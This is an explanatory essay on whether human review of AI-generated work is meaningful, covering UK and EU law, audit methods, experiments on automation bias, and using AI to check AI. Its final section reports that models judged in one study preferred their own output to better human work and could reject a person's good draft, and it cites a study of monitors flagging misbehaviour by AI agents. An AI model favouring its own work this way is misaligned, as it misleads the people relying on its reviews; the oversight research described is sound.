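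The UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since February 2026, organisations may take most such decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

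The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists five criteria for meaningful human review in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limitations, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer has to do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement in their cases. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* report (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming in November.

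Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to override the output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much ("automation bias"). These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

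One duty in the AI Act already applies to ordinary office tools. Employers must take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff who use AI, though under the July amendments employers need not guarantee any particular level. An employer could meet this duty with a training course and still leave staff no time to check the AI's output.

### Which work the rules cover

Most everyday drafting and summarising falls outside these rules. The UK provisions apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a significant effect and no human is meaningfully involved. A lease summary, a news article or a memo on where to open an office does not determine anyone's rights, so someone who approves it unread breaks none of these rules. They may still breach a professional duty, as did the lawyers whose citations were invented. Public bodies often have further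 obligations to review automated decisions that fall outside Article 22, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government technology office.

The rules on solely automated decisions cover some paperwork that looks routine. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO examined how more than 30 employers use tools that score job applicants. Most of them believed that the tools only supported their hiring managers' decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager trained to review every candidate concentrates on those the tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

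Like the review threshold in the queueing model, the manager's approach reserves scarce time for the cases that seem to deserve it. That can be sensible for a batch of lease summaries, but the law applies to each job applicant separately, and reviewing a green candidate carefully does nothing for a red one.

Regulators have so far targeted decisions made with no human review, which are an easier target than token review. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine does not show how a regulator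 would treat a reviewer who approves everything in seconds.

### Conditions an observer can check

An observer can see whether the reviewer was in a position to do a meaningful review, even though no one can directly see whether the review was meaningful. The regulators' criteria amount to five conditions.

| Condition | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes available per item, compared with the minutes a proper check takes | A daily quota that nobody tested |
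| Competence | The reviewer can explain how the tool goes wrong and roughly how often | Training that covers only which buttons to press |
| Evidence | The reviewer can open the source material, and does | The reviewer sees only a summary or a score |
| Authority | A rejected draft stops | The draft goes out with the objection on file |
| No penalty | Reviewers who rejected drafts suffered no harm from it | Rejections count against a target |

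A reviewer with formal authority over AI output may be unable to use that authority in practice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a manager who sees that a performance alert names the wrong employee but has never learned how to change the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that stops the work. An organisation can find out which it has by rejecting a test draft and checking whether the draft still reaches the client.

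Penalties for overruling an algorithm are harder to notice because they can be unintentional. When Poland's public employment service introduced an algorithm, its handbook stated that the system would record any change staff made. According to the Dutch authority, staff feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm. The authority recommends that organisations check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes made in overruling the output. If an employer investigates only the cases where a reviewer disagreed with the machine, agreeing is safer for the reviewer even when the machine is wrong.

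The Dutch authority stresses that its list of questions is not a checklist. It has since published final guidelines, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). A reviewer can meet all five conditions and still not read the draft, so the conditions are better for showing that a review could not have worked than for showing that it did.

### Sixty summaries in three hours

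Suppose a British council uses AI to summarise applications for hardship payments. Each summary is 300 words long and ends with a recommendation to pay or refuse. An officer receives 60 of them at two o'clock and has until five to approve or reject each one. The officer has ten years' experience, can open every file and may overrule any recommendation, so the council believes it has a human in the loop.

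The files average 4,000 words. At 240 words a minute, the officer needs 75 minutes to read the summaries, which leaves 105 minutes for the files. Each file takes almost 17 minutes, so the officer can read six in full. Reading all 60 summaries and files would take about 18 hours.

The officer could instead look up three decisive facts in each file, such as income, rent and savings. At a minute per fact, the officer has time to do this for 35 applicants and would decide the other 25 cases after reading only the AI's summary. Even for the 35, this check would miss a letter about an illness if the summary left it out.

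Rejecting a recommendation may also take longer than approving it. If the officer has to write a ten-minute explanation for each rejection and none for an approval, ten rejections would use up nearly all of the 105 minutes. This extra work would discourage the officer from disagreeing, even though nobody at the council has threatened them.

Under the ICO's draft criteria, the 25 applicants have probably had solely automated decisions, despite the officer's competence and authority. The council could give the officer ten applications per afternoon, which is about as many as one person can read in full. Or it could accept that the decisions are automated and offer applicants the legal safeguards, though hardship files often contain health details, for which the law sets stricter conditions. The ICO gives employers the same choice between real review and safeguards. If the 60 summaries described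 supplier contracts, data protection law would not require review or safeguards, and checking the summaries of the 35 most valuable contracts might be a reasonable use of three hours.

### What a rejection rate can and cannot show

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers reject AI output, and the Dutch authority asks about this, but the count alone doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers let through. If the officer rejects two of the 60 recommendations, the AI may have made only two mistakes, or it may have made twelve and the officer noticed two. The Polish case suggests a third possibility, that the officer noticed all twelve but was afraid to reject more than two.

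Planted errors can show whether a reviewer rejects little because the output is good or because the checking is poor. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 real summaries and reject 20, all with good reason. Their manager has also mixed in 50 summaries with known errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real summaries rejected | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
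| Estimated faulty summaries among the 1,000 | 20 ÷ 0.9 = 22 | 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 |
| Estimated faulty summaries approved | 2 | 80 |

The two rejection rates are identical, but Reviewer B has probably approved about 40 times as many faulty summaries. The estimate for B is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, B's true catch rate could plausibly lie between 11% and 33%, which would mean about 60 to 180 faulty summaries. The estimate also assumes the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. For example, a manager who plants only invented names will overrate a reviewer who catches those but misses omissions.

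A second review avoids that assumption because it uses real errors. A colleague could take 100 of the 980 summaries a reviewer approved and compare them with the complete files. If the colleague finds eight faulty summaries, about 78 of the 980 are probably faulty. If the colleague finds none, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or about 29 summaries. Checking 100 summaries at 18 minutes each takes about 30 hours, and the colleague may overlook the same things as the first reviewer.

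Neither method distinguishes a reviewer who missed an error from one who noticed it and kept quiet. To tell them apart, the organisation could ask reviewers to record their own judgement on some cases before they see the AI's, as the radiologists did. The Dutch authority similarly suggests having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. If their independent decisions often differ from the AI's but they rarely overrule it, the cause may be pressure or undue deference.

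A high rejection rate doesn't prove that oversight is meaningful either. Some reviewers reject sound output because they distrust algorithms, and others send drafts back over the wording. The physicians who edited faulty replies to patients but left the errors in would have looked diligent by this measure. An organisation therefore also needs to know how many correct drafts its reviewers reject.

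### Whether to require review that may not work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making it seem acceptable to use faulty or controversial systems as long as a human is watching. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that its planned oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review.

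The planted-error experiments support the claim that reviewers often fail, but they don't show that reviewers always fail, since the chest radiologists investigated the AI's marks and sometimes changed their diagnoses. Green was also writing about government algorithms, such as those that score people for risk. A reviewer can check a written summary against a file, which isn't possible with a prediction about the future. But the officer with 60 summaries is close to Green's concern, because the council can tell applicants that a person decided every case, which gives them less reason to ask how the AI reached its recommendation. The Dutch authority reports a related warning from Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that the reviewer may take the blame for a bad decision to use the system at all.

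Others would respond to weak review by reviewing less as AI output improves. Checking takes time, and in Lijo's model the best amount of checking falls as errors become rarer. Stein grants in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that checking less can be "an efficient response to cognitive cost", but warns that people learn to stop checking reliable systems. The case for less human review is strongest where another method works better, as with the automated check that stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did.

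Green and the advocates of lighter review can agree that an approval nobody thinks about is not a safeguard. Green would make the organisation justify using the system, but the advocates would let it run with less supervision if errors are rare enough. The right choice depends on how often the output is wrong and who is harmed when it is, since a hardship applicant who wrongly loses a payment does not benefit from the time the council saved. An organisation that has measured neither how often its tool is wrong nor how many of those errors its reviewers catch can't justify lighter review or claim that its present review works.

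### A planned reduction in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can reduce human review in planned stages. In October 2026 the state let an AI system from Nolla Health begin issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 only after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

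For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before anyone uses it. For the next 400, the physician can only correct it later. These prescriptions would count as automated decisions under the ICO's draft criteria, though those have no force in Utah. After that, the weekly sample mainly shows how often the system goes wrong, because most patients' prescriptions will never reach a physician.

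The stages also limit what the physicians can learn. If they find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 without an error that limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians would notice any error. If they approved the first 100 by reflex, a perfect record would mean little, so planted errors would be useful here too. The schedule would be more convincing if each step depended on a measured error rate as well as the number of patients.

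Even so, Utah's reduction differs from the rise in approvals among the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*, which apparently happened without anyone deciding that they should check less. If the reviewers did become less careful, nobody chose a level of risk, limited the work to changes that could do little damage, or arranged to sample the approved changes later to catch what they missed. Utah knows which patients' prescriptions a physician approved in advance, and it could go back to requiring advance approval if the sample turned up too many errors. Nobody can tell from a code approval alone whether the reviewer read the change properly.

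## What keeps checking thorough?

Utah can decide in advance how many prescriptions a physician must approve, but not how carefully the physician reads them. Reminders to be careful do little, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Employers can instead change the conditions people work under by making each check take less effort, getting reviewers to think before they see the AI's answer, counting checking as work, sending reviewers fewer drafts, or giving part of the checking to another AI.

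### Cheaper checks

Clicking "approve" takes almost no effort, so checking has to be easy enough that reviewers will do it. Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people examined AI answers more closely when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Explanations from the AI reduced overreliance only when they made checking easier or the consequences clearer. Jarmak also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI do better together than either did alone, unless the explanations helped the person verify the answer.

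A link to the relevant clause lets the analyst with the lease summary check whether the notice period is twelve months, whereas a paragraph explaining why it is twelve months only adds reading. If finding the passage behind each of 100 statements takes three minutes, checking them all takes five hours. Links that cut this to half a minute per statement reduce the total to 50 minutes.

Faster checks should also lead people to check more drafts. In Bartolucci and Vivo's first workflow, the reviewer lets a draft through unchecked if its chance of an error is below 10.6%. If links let the reviewer remove risk twice as fast and nothing else changes, the threshold halves to 5.3%. A draft with a 50% chance of an error then gets about 34 minutes of checking instead of 46, and the chance that an error remains falls from 11% to 5%.

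But a link can also lead the reviewer to the wrong place. A link to clause 14 would have confirmed the wrong notice period without showing the amendment that replaced the clause, and the two missing exit dates would have had no link. Jarmak similarly warns that interfaces that select evidence for the reviewer may leave out whatever would have shown the output to be wrong. The experiments concerned decisions made with AI advice, so we can only guess how much links would help someone checking a contract.

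Shorter drafts also take less work to check. Jarmak points out that a large code change with weak tests takes much more effort to check than to accept, because the reviewer has to work out how the parts behave together. A longer explanation from the AI gives the reviewer more to read but no additional test. The AI could split the lease summary into separate pages on notice, penalties and rent, each with the relevant clauses attached. But some errors, like the wrong notice period, would affect more than one page, so someone would still have to read the pages together.

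### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists this way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested a swap, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong.

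In one design, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately chose the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time. People who had a forcing step (answering first, waiting or clicking) chose correctly 27% of the time, and people working without AI did so 49% of the time. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice. Across all the questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, people did equally well with and without a forcing step. Answering first was not reliably better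 than waiting or clicking, though the experiment may have been too small to show a difference.

In this experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found little difference in average ratings between the forcing designs and the ordinary ones, though it is often cited as evidence that users dislike the designs that protect them. On a five-point scale of whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be chance. They found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Any dislike might well be stronger in an office, where people would meet the same interruption forty times a day.

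The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who found the best complete swap when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

A later test on office-style writing was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Three tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

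People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changed steps, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions. But neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the group with no questions to judge the drafts correctly. Participants rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, so users' ratings are a poor guide to what works.

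Ghosh's participants answered their questions with the AI's plan already in front of them, so they did not have to form a view of their own first. The chest radiologists formed their own view first, which gave them something to compare with the AI's marks. Similarly, an analyst could spend five minutes, before opening the summary, listing what a tenant needs to know about leaving early. If the list included "when can we leave?", the analyst would more easily notice that the exit dates were missing. This takes time, though, and in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, people with only ten minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start.

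Jarmak suggests saving such interruptions for the moment of approval, and for cases where a shallow check is both likely and dangerous. The question should be hard to answer without looking at the evidence. For example, a reviewer asked which amendment last changed the notice period has to open the file, whereas anyone can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this". Still, people may learn to type meaningless answers, and a company that judges the step by user satisfaction will probably remove it. Jarmak would allow people to skip it in an emergency if they record who did so and why.

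### A named checker with time for the job

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a rare case in which somebody planned the checking, did it under their name and tried to estimate its cost. The case is a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK business school, with one half on microeconomics, one on macroeconomics and a single exam covering both. In 2024/25 the lecturer for the second half used Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user uploads, to make a podcast, a set of common questions and a study guide for each week.

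The teaching assistant who led the tutorials checked every item against the slides and readings. Where the material was vague or did not match the course, the teaching assistant changed the instructions or generated the passage again. Students received the materials with the teaching assistant's name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The first half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before, so the researchers could compare how marks in the two halves changed from one year to the next.

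| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, never had AI materials | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Second half, had checked AI materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

The estimated benefit is the difference between the two changes:

0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks

Most of that comes from the fall in the first half, and the rise in the second could be chance. The average drops to 1.56 marks and is no longer statistically significant if the researchers leave out the five weakest students in the earlier year's second half.

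The result for weaker students is more robust. In the second half, the number of students with fewer than 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class grade, fell from 20 to 9 from one year to the next. In the first half, it rose from 6 to 16. Removing the lowest marks from the earlier year barely changed this result. But each year had a different group of only 85 students, and students may have moved revision time from the first half to the second.

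Dang and Nguyen argue that the checking mattered because weaker students are the least able to spot an AI's mistakes. Their data cannot show this, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Extra study guides with practice questions might have helped weaker students even if nobody had checked them. The study also measured the students' marks and not the assistant's accuracy, so nobody knows how many errors the assistant missed.

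The assistant in the study estimated that producing and checking a week's materials took about half an hour, or two and a half hours over five weeks, which is less than two minutes per student. These estimates may be low, since just listening to the podcast would take about ten minutes, leaving at most twenty for the questions, the study guide and any corrections.

In interviews, students based their trust on the person. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," one said, meaning the graduate teaching assistant. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that this kind of trust carries a risk, because a label can stay on the materials after the checking has become cursory. They recommend logging the time spent on each item and the changes made to it, so that a decline in checking shows up before it affects students. They also want universities to count the hours spent checking in staff workloads, because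 otherwise the saving from AI would become unpaid work for graduates on insecure contracts.

Naming someone to check the output is not enough if they don't have time to do it, as the approvals at Pinsent Masons showed. A log of checking time doesn't show whether someone spent an hour reading carefully or just had the document open, and staff may see it as surveillance. A firm could plant errors and compare how many each person catches with the time they logged. But researchers have not yet shown that people check more thoroughly when their employer records and pays for the time.

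### Fewer drafts

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, has tried to protect its checkers by limiting what each person can send them. Volunteer moderators screen the papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in only two papers a month. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

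Despite its author cap, arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years, so October looks like an ordinary month. It also has one more day than September, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. One month's figures are not enough to show whether the cap slowed submissions.

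The limit may have only a small effect. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns submitting. The limit also doesn't restrict the number of submitters. If AI helps thousands more people write one paper each, all of them stay within the limit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the submission cap, moderators' time determines how much science enters the record each month, even though AI tools let researchers get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, which gives researchers more to lose from a risky submission. The cap does treat a careful, productive researcher like someone who floods the site. But moderators' time was already limited, and without any cap they would have to spend less time on each paper or let the queue grow.

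An office has an advantage over arXiv because a manager can limit how many drafts reach each reviewer. A limit per sender would not be enough, since twenty colleagues sending two drafts each would still send forty. Fewer arrivals also mean much shorter waits, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's example. The firm loses some useful drafts this way, and it has to make sure the drafts it turns away don't go to clients unchecked.

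### AI that checks AI

For some work, a computer can settle whether the output is right. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports separate computer checks that confirmed it. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they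 meant, but they do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

A program can check a few things in ordinary documents almost as reliably. It can recalculate the interest on $10,000, confirm that a cited case exists, or compare a quotation with the speech it came from. Jarmak recommends using exact rules for exact errors like these and reserving AI models for questions that depend on context. Such checks would have caught CNET's compound interest mistake and the false Poilievre quotation without relying on a tired editor.

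No program can prove that a lease summary includes everything that matters, or that one city is a better place for an office than another. An AI model that reviews such work has to use judgement, and its judgement may favour AI output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference could reject a person's good draft and approve a worse one of its own.

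The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) come from a single organisation and include designing graphics and planning research projects. Models may judge work more fairly when its quality depends less on taste.

Using a different model as the reviewer avoids some of this bias, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often. Models acting as judges also overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

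Suppose two models each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions and will choose the same wrong answer on about 3 of those. Now suppose the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50 questions, as in Kim and colleagues' data, they will give the same wrong answer on 30.

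| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 3 | 30 |
| Total on which they agree | 813 | 880 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

An answer from one model is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, an answer that a second model agreed with would be wrong only 0.4% of the time. With shared errors, the rate is 3.4%, about eight times as high. The problem can be worse in written work, because comparing two summaries won't reveal that both omit the exit dates.

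Adding more models doesn't guarantee that errors get caught. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer lost the vote when more models chose the same wrong option.

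AI reviewers do much better when they have something definite to compare the output with. The same study used an AI judge with experts' reference answers to flag wrong or invented legal citations. The judge agreed in 91% of cases with a team of three legal experts who had verified each citation individually. In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer that could look up company filings and had information on how common errors were let no wrong figures through. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. People reading quickly would be unlikely to match these results.

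AI can also choose which cases people check. Jarmak describes a study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases an automated monitor flagged caught about 15% more misbehaviour by AI agents than having them oversee everything, at the same false alarm rate. The setting was artificial, and even a 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 needless checks per million harmless actions.

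The firm could use the two models in the example to sort work in the same way. With shared errors, the models disagree on 120 of the 1,000 questions, and the first model is wrong on 70 of those. A person who checks only the 120 finds 70 of the first model's 100 errors with about an eighth of the work. The other 30 are among the 880 answers on which the models agree, where errors are rare and a tired reviewer is most likely to miss them. Checking a random 100 of those 880 would turn up about three errors, enough to show the firm that its two models share mistakes.
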